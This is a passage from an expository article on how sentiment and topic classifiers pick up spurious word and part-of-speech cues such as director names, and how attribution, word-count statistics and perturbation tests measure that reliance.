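# Spurious word and part-of-speech cues in sentiment and topic classifiers: measuring them with attribution and testing them by perturbation

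## What lexical and part-of-speech cues are

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels the writer's opinion, usually as positive or negative. A topic classifier labels the subject, such as sport or business. Engineers train most classifiers by adjusting a model until its output matches the known labels of thousands of texts. The trained model may reach the right label using the same features a person would point to, such as the word "dull" in a hostile film review, or using other features, such as the director's name.

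A cue is a feature of the text that a classifier uses to choose a label. A lexical cue is a single word. A part-of-speech cue is a whole grammatical category, such as adjectives for a sentiment classifier or proper nouns for a news classifier. A cue is genuine if the meaning of the task makes it relevant to the label, and spurious if it predicts the label in the training data without being relevant in this way. A classifier that depends on a spurious cue will fail when the association no longer holds, for instance when it has linked a director's name to positive reviews and that director makes a bad film.

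### Sentiment, topic and the usual datasets

Individual words tend to reveal a text's topic more readily than its sentiment. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), an early study of classifiers trained on film reviews, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan observed that keywords alone often identify a topic, whereas "How could anyone sit through this movie?" is clearly hostile but contains no obviously negative word. Their best classifier labelled 82.9% of reviews correctly, while similar methods at the time reached 90% or more on some news topics.

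SST-2 is one of three collections of labelled text that recur in research on cues. It consists of single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The sentences come from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), which divided 10,662 review snippets from the website Rotten Tomatoes into 11,855 sentences and had people rate every phrase. The two-label version became widely used through *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks.

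IMDB consists of 50,000 full film reviews, half positive and half negative. No film appears in both the training and test halves, so a classifier cannot gain test accuracy by memorising the names of characters. However, directors and actors work on many films, so their names appear in both halves.

AG News consists of the titles and short descriptions of news articles. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, assembled 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing. An earlier version of the paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists four classes of equal size: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. A simple model that used word counts and ignored word order classified almost 89% of the test items correctly. Most items can therefore be classified from their individual words, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how much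 a particular word, such as "marathon" or "Microsoft", contributes.

### Tokens, tags and fine-tuning

For most current models, a program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Film" is normally one token, but an uncommon surname may become two or three. Getting a single score for the name then requires combining the scores of its pieces.

A part of speech is the grammatical category of a word in its sentence, and a program called a tagger assigns it. The survey *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) explains that the tagger uses the word's place in the sentence. This is necessary because the same string can belong to several categories. Pang and colleagues gave the example of "love", which expresses an opinion in "I love this movie" but not in "This is a love story".

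Part-of-speech categories are partly a matter of convention. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, begin with a Greek grammar of about 100 BC whose eight parts of speech do not include the adjective. Two modern tag sets are common in English. The older one, from a collection of parsed sentences called the Penn Treebank, has fine-grained tags such as NN for a noun and VB for a verb. The coarser one, listed in Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, has ADJ for adjectives, NOUN for common nouns, PROPN for proper nouns, VERB for verbs and a dozen or so others. The choice of tag set can affect an experiment. According to *POS tags*, an older page of the Universal Dependencies documentation, the word "not" is an adverb in the Penn scheme and a particle in the universal one. Deleting every adverb from "not dull" therefore reverses the opinion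 under the Penn scheme but leaves it unchanged under the universal one.

Words from a single part of speech can predict sentiment to some extent. When Pang and colleagues trained classifiers on only the 2,633 adjectives in their reviews, accuracy was 75% to 78%, depending on the learning method. The same number of the most frequent words, of any category, gave 80% to 81%. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (2019) extended the test to other categories and reported accuracies of 73% to 78% for adjectives alone, 70% to 76% for nouns alone and 63% to 67% for verbs alone. These results show that adjectives are informative about sentiment in film reviews, but they don't show how much a classifier given the whole sentence depends on them. Most of the methods described later are designed to answer that question.

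Many of the classifiers in this research start from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. The usual choices are Google's BERT, from 2018, and Facebook's variant RoBERTa, from 2019, both very small by 2026 standards. To fine-tune the model, an engineer adds a classification head, a final layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text into a probability for each label, then trains the head and usually the rest of the network on labelled examples. Large language models can also classify from a written instruction without fine-tuning, and they need somewhat different tests.

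### Why training picks up a director's name

Standard training minimises the average error over the pooled training examples. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trace the whole problem of spurious cues to this objective. Any correlation that lowers the error is useful to the model, regardless of why a word goes with a label.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in logistic regression, a classifier that gives each word in the vocabulary one weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the sum *s* into a probability that the label is positive, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). During training, each positive text raises the weights of all the words in it and each negative text lowers them, by an amount proportional to the gap between *p* and the correct answer (1 for positive, 0 for negative). If "spielberg" occurs in forty positive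 reviews and ten negative ones, its weight will normally rise, by the same rule as the weight of "masterpiece".

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, found this pattern in a classifier of that kind. They call their data IMDB, but it is the set of 10,662 snippets behind SST-2. The words with large positive weights included "spielberg" as well as "masterpiece" and "enjoyable". The words with large negative weights included "boring", "failure" and "seagal", for Steven Seagal, an actor in martial-arts films. "Seagal" had a larger negative weight than "failure".

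An ordinary accuracy test would not expose this. If the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, Spielberg's films are well liked in both, so his name helps the classifier. The cue does harm when the texts change, or when the result affects the people a word describes. Wang and Culotta's other example is a filter for abusive comments that treats the names of ethnic groups as signs of abuse, because abuse often targets those groups.

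Fine-tuned networks have no single weight per word, but training also pushes them to associate a word with the label it often appears with. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on it. Before fine-tuning, the words nearest to the neutral noun "movie" in the model's internal representation included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included negative words such as "disappointing" and "flawed".

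A classifier can learn a spurious word cue from few examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one actor's name in positive IMDB reviews and another's in negative ones, changing only 0.3% of the training set. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews, then swapped the names in the test reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original actor and 54% with the "negative" actor. On negative reviews, swapping in the "positive" actor cut accuracy from 70% to 33%. When the planted names reached 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong name. In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues reused the design with names in 5% of reviews, training only the final layer of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87% when the name agreed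 with the label, 76% on the original reviews and 57% when the name contradicted the label.

Under the logistic regression rule, the adjustment shrinks as *p* nears the right answer, so a spurious word such as a name should gain weight mainly from texts in which the other words leave the outcome in doubt. An experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues on short biographies fits this. They trained classifiers to tell two professions apart on data where gender nearly always matched the profession, then reversed the match at test time. Accuracy fell to an average of 28% for pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, compared with 58% for dissimilar pairs, such as DJ and nurse. There were only five pairs of each kind, and results varied considerably within each group.

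### Correlation, use and illegitimacy

The complaint that a classifier "relies on a spurious word" combines three claims, and writers often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

A correlation between a word and a label is a property of the data. One can measure it without a model by comparing how often the label occurs among texts that contain the word with how often it occurs among texts that do not.

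A claim that a model uses the word is about one trained model, so the evidence has to come from that model. One can look up the word's weight in logistic regression but not in BERT, and correlation turns out to be a poor substitute. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, collected surface patterns that predict labels, then had a language model rewrite texts to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped, the classifier had been using the pattern. One of their tasks was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of one label by about ten, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa used this pattern. Three other patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although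 both had trained on the same data.

For sentiment, they tested five strongly correlated word features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and found that BERT used none of them. This result needs careful interpretation because they describe these features as sentiment words, and every rewrite had to preserve the sentiment. A competent classifier should not change its prediction when "dull" is replaced with "tedious". The test also covered only one model and one training run, and it does not show whether changing a director's name would have affected the prediction.

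The opposite mismatch is also possible. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that a pretrained model may already associate a famous actor with praise or ridicule before fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data could then miss a word that the model uses.

Calling a classifier's use of a word illegitimate is a claim about the task, which neither word counts nor measurements on the model can establish. "Dull" and "seagal" may correlate with negative reviews equally well and carry equal weight, but "dull" expresses an opinion of the film while "seagal" names a person in it. Recognizing that difference takes an account of what the label means and the judgement of people who understand it. Their intuition is not always quick. Pang and colleagues asked two graduate students to list words that reveal a reviewer's opinion, and simple classifiers built on the lists scored 58% and 64%. A classifier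 built on a third list, drawn up after a look at word frequencies, scored 69%. That list included "still" and the question mark, which few people would have proposed. "Still" makes sense on reflection, because it appears in sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing", but it is not obvious that it bears on the label in the way "superb" does.

### Two example sentences

Two invented sentences show how the methods work. The first, from a film review, is "Spielberg's new film is dull". The correct label is negative, and "dull" is the genuine cue. The proper noun "Spielberg" pushes a classifier like Wang and Culotta's towards positive. Such a classifier might still predict negative because "dull" outweighs the name, so a correct prediction does not show that the name had no effect. The sentence also has two adjectives, "new" and "dull", and a total for adjectives would combine them even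 though only "dull" expresses an opinion.

The second is the news headline "Microsoft sponsors Seattle marathon". The correct label is Sports, as the common noun "marathon" indicates. Both proper nouns suggest technology, since Microsoft is a software company with its headquarters near Seattle. Relying on these names is less clearly a mistake than relying on "Spielberg", because many news stories that name a company really are about that company.

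Two kinds of methods, attribution and perturbation, can show how a classifier handles these sentences. Attribution assigns each token a number that estimates how much it contributed to one prediction. Perturbation means changing the input, for example by replacing Spielberg with an unknown director, and measuring how the prediction changes.

It is best to decide what counts as spurious before looking at any scores, since afterwards it is tempting to apply the word to whatever scored unexpectedly high. From there the work runs as follows:

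1. Decide from the meaning of the task which cues are spurious.
2. Search the training data for suspect words.
3. Measure the classifier's reliance on them with attribution scores, by word and by part of speech.
4. Check that the attribution method is not itself producing the pattern.
5. Change single words and watch the prediction.
6. Remove or replace a whole part of speech.
7. If the classifier is a prompted language model, test it with part-of-speech patterns.
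8. Retrain against the cue and test the new classifier on data from another source.
9. Weigh the attribution and perturbation results together.

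## Deciding which cues are spurious

Most people will agree that a sentiment classifier should use "dull" rather than "Spielberg". Wang and Culotta relied on this kind of agreement when they defined a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. Two annotators applied this test to words that correlated strongly with a label and agreed about 96% of the time. They differed mainly over slang and abbreviations.

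Other words are harder to classify. "Not" occurs in both "not good" and "not bad", so it doesn't determine the sentiment by itself, but a reader needs it to label either phrase correctly. "NATO" in a headline usually means that the story belongs under World news, and NATO's involvement is part of the reason. Researchers have proposed more exact criteria, but these give different answers for such words, and under the strictest one even "dull" is spurious.

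### Every single-word correlation as spurious

In a language understanding task, according to Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that for every word *w*,

*P*(positive | *w* occurs) = 0.5

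Gardner and colleagues use the word "amazing" as an example. It is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear under negation, in sarcasm or in a metaphor, and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. They argue that a text's meaning lies in how its words combine. A model that has linked "amazing" to praise has therefore learned something about reviewers' habits but little about how English expresses an opinion.

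By this criterion, "Spielberg", "dull", "not" and "NATO" are all spurious wherever they predict a label. The criterion sounds extreme but has two advantages. First, researchers can apply it by counting, without judging what a word means, and Gardner and colleagues built a significance test on it. Second, it covers errors that intuition tends to miss, such as a classifier misreading "never dull" because it always treats "dull" as negative.

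They also offer a simple model of how such correlations get into data. Imagine someone drawing reviews from an ideal collection in which "amazing" is equally common under both labels. Whenever a negative review containing "amazing" comes up, the person throws it back with probability *r* and draws again. For every positive review with the word that enters the dataset, only 1 − *r* negative ones do, so

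*P*(positive | "amazing" occurs) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, two thirds of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't help, because the proportion converges to two thirds.

Whether a cue like "amazing" is a problem depends on the purpose, as Gardner and colleagues concede. It is useful to someone who wants accurate labels on film reviews, and is a "red herring" only for someone who wants to build or test a machine that understands how language conveys sentiment. People who audit a working classifier usually want accurate labels, and for them the criterion flags too many cues. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava's statistical filter for spurious patterns returned ten word features for SST-2 and ten for IMDB, which they themselves describe as ordinary sentiment words.

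*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) also uses a training set of four phrases to illustrate a logical difficulty with balancing. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the pair "very good" as positive and then misread "not very good". Preventing such errors would require balancing all pairs of words, then all triples, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the data contain nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful intermediate level of balancing exists.

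### Predicting the label without affecting it

Gardner and colleagues' criterion concerns whether a word predicts the label, not whether changing the word would change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show how much these two properties can differ.

Every sentence in the toy language has three parts: a food, a linking phrase such as "was" or "was not", and an adjective phrase such as "delicious" or "disappointing". The linking phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment. The food determines only what the sentence is about. Each sentence starts from a joint choice of food and sentiment, with these probabilities:

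| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The number α, between −1 and 1, expresses how strongly the reviewers prefer pizza, with *P*(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so the word "pizza" is informative about the label. But the label does not depend on the word, since replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment.

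The reverse case comes from the choice of wording. A positive sentence takes the form "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "was not disappointing" otherwise. A negative sentence takes the form "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "was not delicious" otherwise. Since the two labels are equally common,

*P*(positive | "not") = (1 − β₊) / ((1 − β₊) + (1 − β₋))

*P*(positive | "delicious") = β₊ / (β₊ + (1 − β₋))

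Suppose both β₊ and β₋ are 0.9. Then 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, while "not" is split evenly between the labels. Adding or removing "not" reverses the sentiment of every sentence in the language, yet someone who counted words would conclude that it is harmless or useless. If both values are 0.5, "delicious" also stops predicting the label, even though the label still depends on it. A small imbalance can make "not" predictive. If 5% of positive sentences and 20% of negative ones use negation, 80% of the sentences with "not" are negative.

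Unless α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 0.5, some word in the toy language predicts sentiment, and a larger grammar would add more conditions of this kind. Eisenstein concludes that almost any real dataset will violate Gardner and colleagues' condition, mostly for harmless reasons. The violations worth pursuing are words that predict the label even though changing them would not change it. These words are also the most likely to stop predicting the label in other settings. For example, α would be negative in a town that prefers sushi, and such a town is much easier to imagine than one where "delicious" expresses a negative opinion.

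"Spielberg" has the same role here as "pizza". A film-maker's name could get its α in several ways, and *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two of them for film genres. One is confounding, in which a common cause affects both the name and the label. Fans of romantic comedies may rate every film more generously than horror fans do, so the name of an actor in romantic comedies would be correlated with high ratings. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then names from horror films will be correlated with praise.

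By Eisenstein's criterion, "dull" and "not" are genuine cues because changing them changes the opinion. In the toy language, the food is irrelevant to the sentiment but directly determines what the sentence is about. A news topic is much closer to what a sentence is about than to whether the writer approves, so "NATO" is genuine for a topic classifier, though the same name can be spurious for a sentiment classifier applied to the same text.

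Eisenstein points out that neither criterion separates "not" from "delicious", because both words can correlate with the label and both affect it. Many people would still want a classifier to learn that "delicious" is favourable without learning that "not" is unfavourable.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish cues that a classifier should ignore from cues that it needs but should not rely on alone. The film title "Titanic" is an example of the first kind. It may correlate with positive labels because of a confounder, such as a search engine that returns favourable reviews of famous films. The word "not" is an example of the second kind, because it affects the label, but its effect depends on the words around it.

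Two probabilities from the study of causation express the difference. The probability of necessity (PN) starts from texts that contain the word and have a certain label. Replace the word with a random alternative that fits the context, and PN is the probability that the label changes. The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from texts that lack the word and have some other label. Put the word in, and PS is the probability that the text acquires the label in question. For a word *x*, a label *y* and the remaining text *c*,

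PN = *P*( *Y*(without *x*) ≠ *y* | *x* present, *c*, *Y* = *y* )

PS = *P*( *Y*(with *x*) = *y* | *x* absent, *c*, *Y* ≠ *y* )

where *Y*( ) is the label the text would have after the change. This is the correct label, as a careful reader would assign it, and has nothing to do with any classifier's prediction. Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for each pair of word and label.

The word "Spielberg" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label. If we replace the name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" with other directors' names, every version is still positive, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0. If we change a negative sentence about someone else's film, such as "Her new film is dull", to "Spielberg's new film is dull", it is still negative, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is also 0.

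The necessity of "not" for the negative label can be estimated by replacing it in sentences such as "The film is not good". Replacing it with "very", "really" or "surprisingly" makes the sentence positive, whereas "hardly" keeps it negative. If nine of ten replacements change the label, PN is 0.9. Sufficiency can be estimated by inserting "not" into positive sentences. "The film is good" becomes negative, but "The cast is famous and the film is superb" can become "The cast is not famous and the film is superb", which is still positive. If three of ten insertions produce a negative sentence, PS is 0.3. These counts are invented, but Joshi and colleagues describe the same pattern of high necessity and low sufficiency for negation words.

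"NATO" is an intermediate case, sometimes necessary for the World label and sometimes sufficient. "NATO votes to admit new members" is World news. Replacing "NATO" with "the African Union" would keep it World news, but replacing it with "FIFA", football's governing body, would make it Sports. Putting "NATO" into the FIFA headline makes it World news, but putting it into "Army team wins relay" leaves a sports story.

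| Word and label | Predicts the label by itself | Changing it changes the label | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg", positive | Yes, if his films are well liked | No | About 0 | About 0 |
| "dull", negative | Yes | Usually, in a short sentence | High in a short sentence, lower in a long review | High, with exceptions such as "never dull" |
| "not", negative | Only if negation is more common in negative texts | Usually, in a short sentence | High | Low |
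| "NATO", World | Yes | Sometimes | Middling | Middling |

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 − PS, so "Spielberg" scores 1 and "not", in the example above, scores 0.7. They acknowledge that this definition may be too strict. Context can change the effect of almost any word, so almost every word is spurious to some degree, which is close to the starting position of Gardner and colleagues. In practice, Joshi and colleagues suggest treating a word with high sufficiency as non-spurious. The scheme is more useful for separating words with low sufficiency into irrelevant ones, such as the director's name, and necessary ones, such as "not".

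Names occasionally affect the opinion a text expresses. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a film "on a similar level as Titanic", and "The director is no Spielberg" would be another. Low necessity is only weak evidence that a word is irrelevant. In a review that calls a film dull, tedious and badly acted, replacing "dull" changes nothing because the other words carry the same opinion. Many genuine sentiment words in long IMDB reviews will have low necessity for this reason, so it is better to judge them by their sufficiency or in short sentences.

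The difference between irrelevant and necessary words matters in practice. Joshi and colleagues compared two features of the sentence pairs in MNLI: a planted "!!", which is irrelevant, and the word overlap between the two sentences, which is necessary but insufficient. Removing the "!!" from the internal representation of a RoBERTa model made little difference to accuracy, while removing the overlap reduced it sharply.

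Necessary words are also harder to test. If the label doesn't depend on a name, one can swap the name and check that the prediction stays the same. Replacing "not" with "also" should change the prediction, so a change isn't evidence of a fault. One can instead keep the feature and vary its surroundings, but the result then depends on the surroundings chosen. On sentence pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first, the same RoBERTa model was right 94% of the time on ordinary MNLI pairs and 56% of the time on HANS, a set designed to expose reliance on overlap. Joshi and colleagues note that HANS also requires grammatical knowledge that MNLI rarely does, such as how the passive works, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with overlap.

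### Adjectives as evidence of sentiment

A sentiment classifier that relies mostly on adjectives may be working correctly, since reviewers express much of their opinion through them. Relying on an adjective is spurious when the adjective expresses no opinion or when the context should override the adjective.

"Animated" is an example of the first. It had a large positive weight in Wang and Culotta's classifier, and they judged it spurious, presumably because it names a kind of film. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested neutral adjectives more systematically, using short sentences such as "That is a private aircraft". After fine-tuning on SST-2, BERT failed to give a neutral result for 95% of the sentences and RoBERTa for 82%. Those figures exaggerate the problem because SST-2 has no neutral label. Ribeiro and colleagues had to count a positive probability between one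 third and two thirds as neutral, and the models had not been trained to produce probabilities in that range.

Their negation tests are more informative about the second situation. In "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the last clause cancels the ordinary negative adjective "awful". BERT got 85% of such sentences wrong and RoBERTa 7%. The late-2019 versions of commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon got 90% to 100% wrong. The two fine-tuned models had made almost no errors on short sentences with plainly opinionated words, and their accuracy on SST-2 was similar, at 93% and 95%. Neither result would have revealed that BERT was far worse than RoBERTa at using context to override an adjective.

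Schwartz and Stanovsky give one example of the same failure in a larger model. A reader can't tell from the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" whether the writer liked the film. A large RoBERTa trained on SST-2 classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, and three attribution methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words.

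Even if an adjective is legitimate evidence, we still have to decide how much weight it deserves. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, propose that a word's effect on the prediction should equal its true effect on the label, which may be large, small or zero. They define the true effect as the average change in the correct label when the word is added and nothing else changes. They give the hard case of a rating such as "8/10" in a film review. The rating can mislead a classifier if the rest of the review is hostile, but it may be the best evidence available if the rest is ambiguous, and a classifier made to ignore ratings would lose that evidence.

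Even a word that expresses feeling can have a much smaller effect on the label than its correlation suggests. IMDB reviews that contain "love" have an 18.4% higher chance of being positive, but Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent*, estimated the word's own effect at 2.9%. They used a neural network to compare the predicted label with and without the word, correcting for the kinds of text in which "love" tends to occur. Part of the gap comes from plot summaries, as in one hostile review that mentions "the girl he loves". Part of it probably comes from redundancy, because a reviewer who loved a film usually says so in other ways too. The small effect is therefore a reason not to give "love" its full correlational weight, but it doesn't show that the word is spurious.

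A word's average effect can hide its influence on the label. In Eisenstein's balanced language, adding "not" turns the positive half of the sentences negative and the negative half positive, so its average effect is zero even though it reverses every label. To describe the effect of such a word, one has to specify the context.

### Names as evidence of topic

The best argument for letting a topic classifier use names comes from Schwartz and Stanovsky, although they were writing about language understanding in general. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what Schwartz and Stanovsky call fallback meanings, assumptions that hold unless the context indicates otherwise. AG News items are short, so they leave many gaps. A person who sees "NATO" in a vague headline will guess World news, and forbidding a classifier to do the same would be odd. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an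 exception for social stereotypes, such as an association between a profession and a gender, where they see good reason to prevent a model from having any default.

The argument for treating a name as a spurious cue is that it still suggests its usual topic when the event belongs to another. A classifier that labels "Microsoft sponsors Seattle marathon" as Sci/Tech has given more weight to the company's usual topic than to the event described. A name's associations also go out of date, as when a country elects a new president.

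Some experimental evidence suggests that topic classifiers depend on names in a way that other classifiers don't. Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024), in *Simpler becomes Harder*, gave classifiers news sentences and versions simplified by language experts, and counted how often the predicted label changed. For a BERT trained on AG News, it changed more than 30% of the time. Masking the names of people, places and organisations made predictions more stable for emotion and fake news, but less stable for topic. A plausible explanation is that the names stayed the same when the other wording changed, which helped keep the topic prediction stable. This shows that the names were useful to the model, but not that the model gave them the right weight.

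It is reasonable to treat a name as evidence of topic unless the words describing the event indicate a different topic. A classifier may use the name in "NATO votes to admit new members", but it should follow "wins relay" in "NATO team wins relay". This also depends on what the labels are for. Veitch and colleagues leave each analyst to judge which dependences to call spurious in a particular application. An editor who wants every story about NATO to reach the foreign desk would be right to file the relay story under World.

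### Writing down the expected edits

These disagreements matter less when analysts describe a cue by stating in advance which edits to the text should leave the label unchanged and which should change it. Ribeiro and colleagues call a check that the label stays the same an invariance test. They call a check for an expected change a directional expectation test, which can also specify that a score should not move in a certain direction. Neither test requires labelled texts, because each compares two predictions by the same classifier. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies this approach to language models that classify from examples in a prompt.

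For the words in this section, the list might look like this:

| Original text | Should leave the label alone | Should change the label |
|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg's new film is dull" | Replace "Spielberg" with an unknown director | Replace "dull" with "superb" |
| "The film is dull" | Replace "dull" with "tedious" | Put "never" before "dull" |
| "The film is not good" | Replace "not good" with "bad" | Delete "not", or replace "good" with "bad" |
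| "NATO votes to admit new members" | Replace "NATO" with "the African Union" | Replace "NATO" with "FIFA" |
| "Microsoft sponsors Seattle marathon" | Replace "Microsoft" with "Local bakery" | Replace "marathon" with "software conference" |

Both columns of tests are necessary because a classifier that gives every text the same label would pass all the invariance tests, and one that reacts to any change would do well on the others. The row for "not" includes an edit that keeps the word and changes its neighbour, since deleting a necessary word cannot show whether the classifier relies on it alone. In the middle column, "NATO" is replaced only with organisations of a similar kind, because a random organisation might change the true topic, and the classifier would then be right to change its prediction.

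Somebody also has to read the edited texts. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 rewrites that had passed their automatic checks and found that six had not kept the correct label. If two people who know the task cannot agree on which column an edit belongs in, the label's definition is unclear for that edit, and it is safer to settle the definition before counting the classifier's answer as an error.

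## Finding suspect words in the training data

A list of edits can only test words that someone already suspects. A collection such as IMDB contains tens of thousands of words, and few people would think to test the name Steven Seagal. Counting how often each word occurs with each label produces a list of candidates before anyone has trained a model.

### The single-word test

Suppose that 100 reviews in a balanced collection contain a certain word, and 80 of them are positive. If the word had no connection with the label, we would expect about 50. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions to judge whether chance could explain the difference:

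*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of texts that contain the word, *p* is the share of those texts with the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected by chance. For two equally common labels *p*₀ is 0.5, and for one of the four topics in AG News it is 0.25. The denominator is the standard deviation of *p* under chance, so *z* is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected shares.

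For 80 positive reviews out of 100, *z* = 0.3 / √(0.25/100) = 0.3 / 0.05 = 6

For 8 positive reviews out of 10, *z* = 0.3 / √(0.25/10) = 0.3 / 0.158 = 1.9

The share is 80% both times, but ten reviews are much weaker evidence. Chance would produce a *z* of 6 or more about once in a billion tries. The formula is an approximation that works best for large *n*. For the ten reviews it gives a probability of 3%, while an exact calculation gives 5.5%, so the exact calculation is better for rare words.

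The test also assumes that the *n* observations are independent. Gardner and colleagues count every occurrence of a word separately, which does little harm in short sentences. In long film reviews it is safer to count a word only once per review, because a review that names Spielberg five times still expresses one opinion. Duplicate texts should be removed before counting. Even then, ten reviews of the same Spielberg film are not independent evidence about his name, so *z* will tend to be too high for names.

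### Correcting for thousands of words

Someone who tests 10,000 irrelevant words and flags each one that has a 5% probability under chance will flag about 500 of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues applied it to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. They allowed a 1% chance of any false alarm across 28,000 words, which raises the cut-off to about *z* = 5. For two equally common labels, the share a word needs to reach a given *z* is

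*p* = 0.5 + *z* / (2√*n*)

At *z* = 5, a word found in 100 reviews passes only if at least 75% of them have the same label, while a word found in 10,000 needs only 52.5%. A word found in fewer than 25 reviews can't pass, even if all of those reviews are positive. Many actors' names will fall into that group. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a dataset of commonsense statements, used the procedure to test 3,852 words, ignored those with fewer than 20 occurrences and flagged 83.

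The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged words, while Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. Ravuru and Srivastava use Benjamini–Hochberg to filter their candidate patterns, then retest the remaining patterns on held-out data.

### Strength and evidence

A large *z* means that an association is unlikely to be chance, but the association may still be weak. Two other statistics measure its strength. The odds ratio divides the odds of a positive label among texts with the word by the odds among texts without it. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the label's share among texts with the word to its share overall:

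PMI = log( *P*(positive | word) / *P*(positive) )

The table applies all three to invented words in a collection of 25,000 reviews, half of them positive, using natural logarithms.

| Positive reviews among those with the word | *z* | Odds ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.47 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 0.47 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.0 | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 5,300 of 10,000 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

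Ranking by PMI puts words that occur only once at the top. Gardner and colleagues note that earlier studies dealt with this by choosing an arbitrary minimum count. Ranking by *z* has the opposite fault, since a very common word weakly associated with a label scores as high as a rarer word with a strong association. In SNLI, the two words with the highest *z* for the "neutral" label were "for" and "to". Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) left such words out of their lists in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* for this reason. A reasonable compromise is to use *z* to select words and the odds ratio to rank them.

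Another option is to add a small constant to every count to keep the odds ratio finite, then divide its logarithm by its standard deviation. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) does this on two benchmarks and keeps the lower of each word's two scores, so a word must stand out in both. For finding spurious cues, words that stand out in only one of two review collections may be more interesting. Unlike "boring", which should be negative in both film and restaurant reviews, "seagal" should be negative only in film reviews.

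### Sorting the list by matching sentences

None of these statistics can separate "spielberg" from "masterpiece", because both are associated with praise. Wang and Culotta tried to automate that separation. For each of four datasets, they first selected the 270 to 366 words with the largest positive or negative weights in a logistic regression classifier.

The ideal way to find out whether a word affects the label is to replace it in many sentences and ask people to label the results. Wang and Culotta considered this infeasible for so many words, so they looked for existing replacements in the data. For each sentence containing the word, they took up to five words on either side as its context. They then used BERT to find the most similar context around a different word, in a sentence that didn't contain the original word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, matched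 "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive.

The estimated effect of a word *w* is the average difference in label over its *N* matched pairs:

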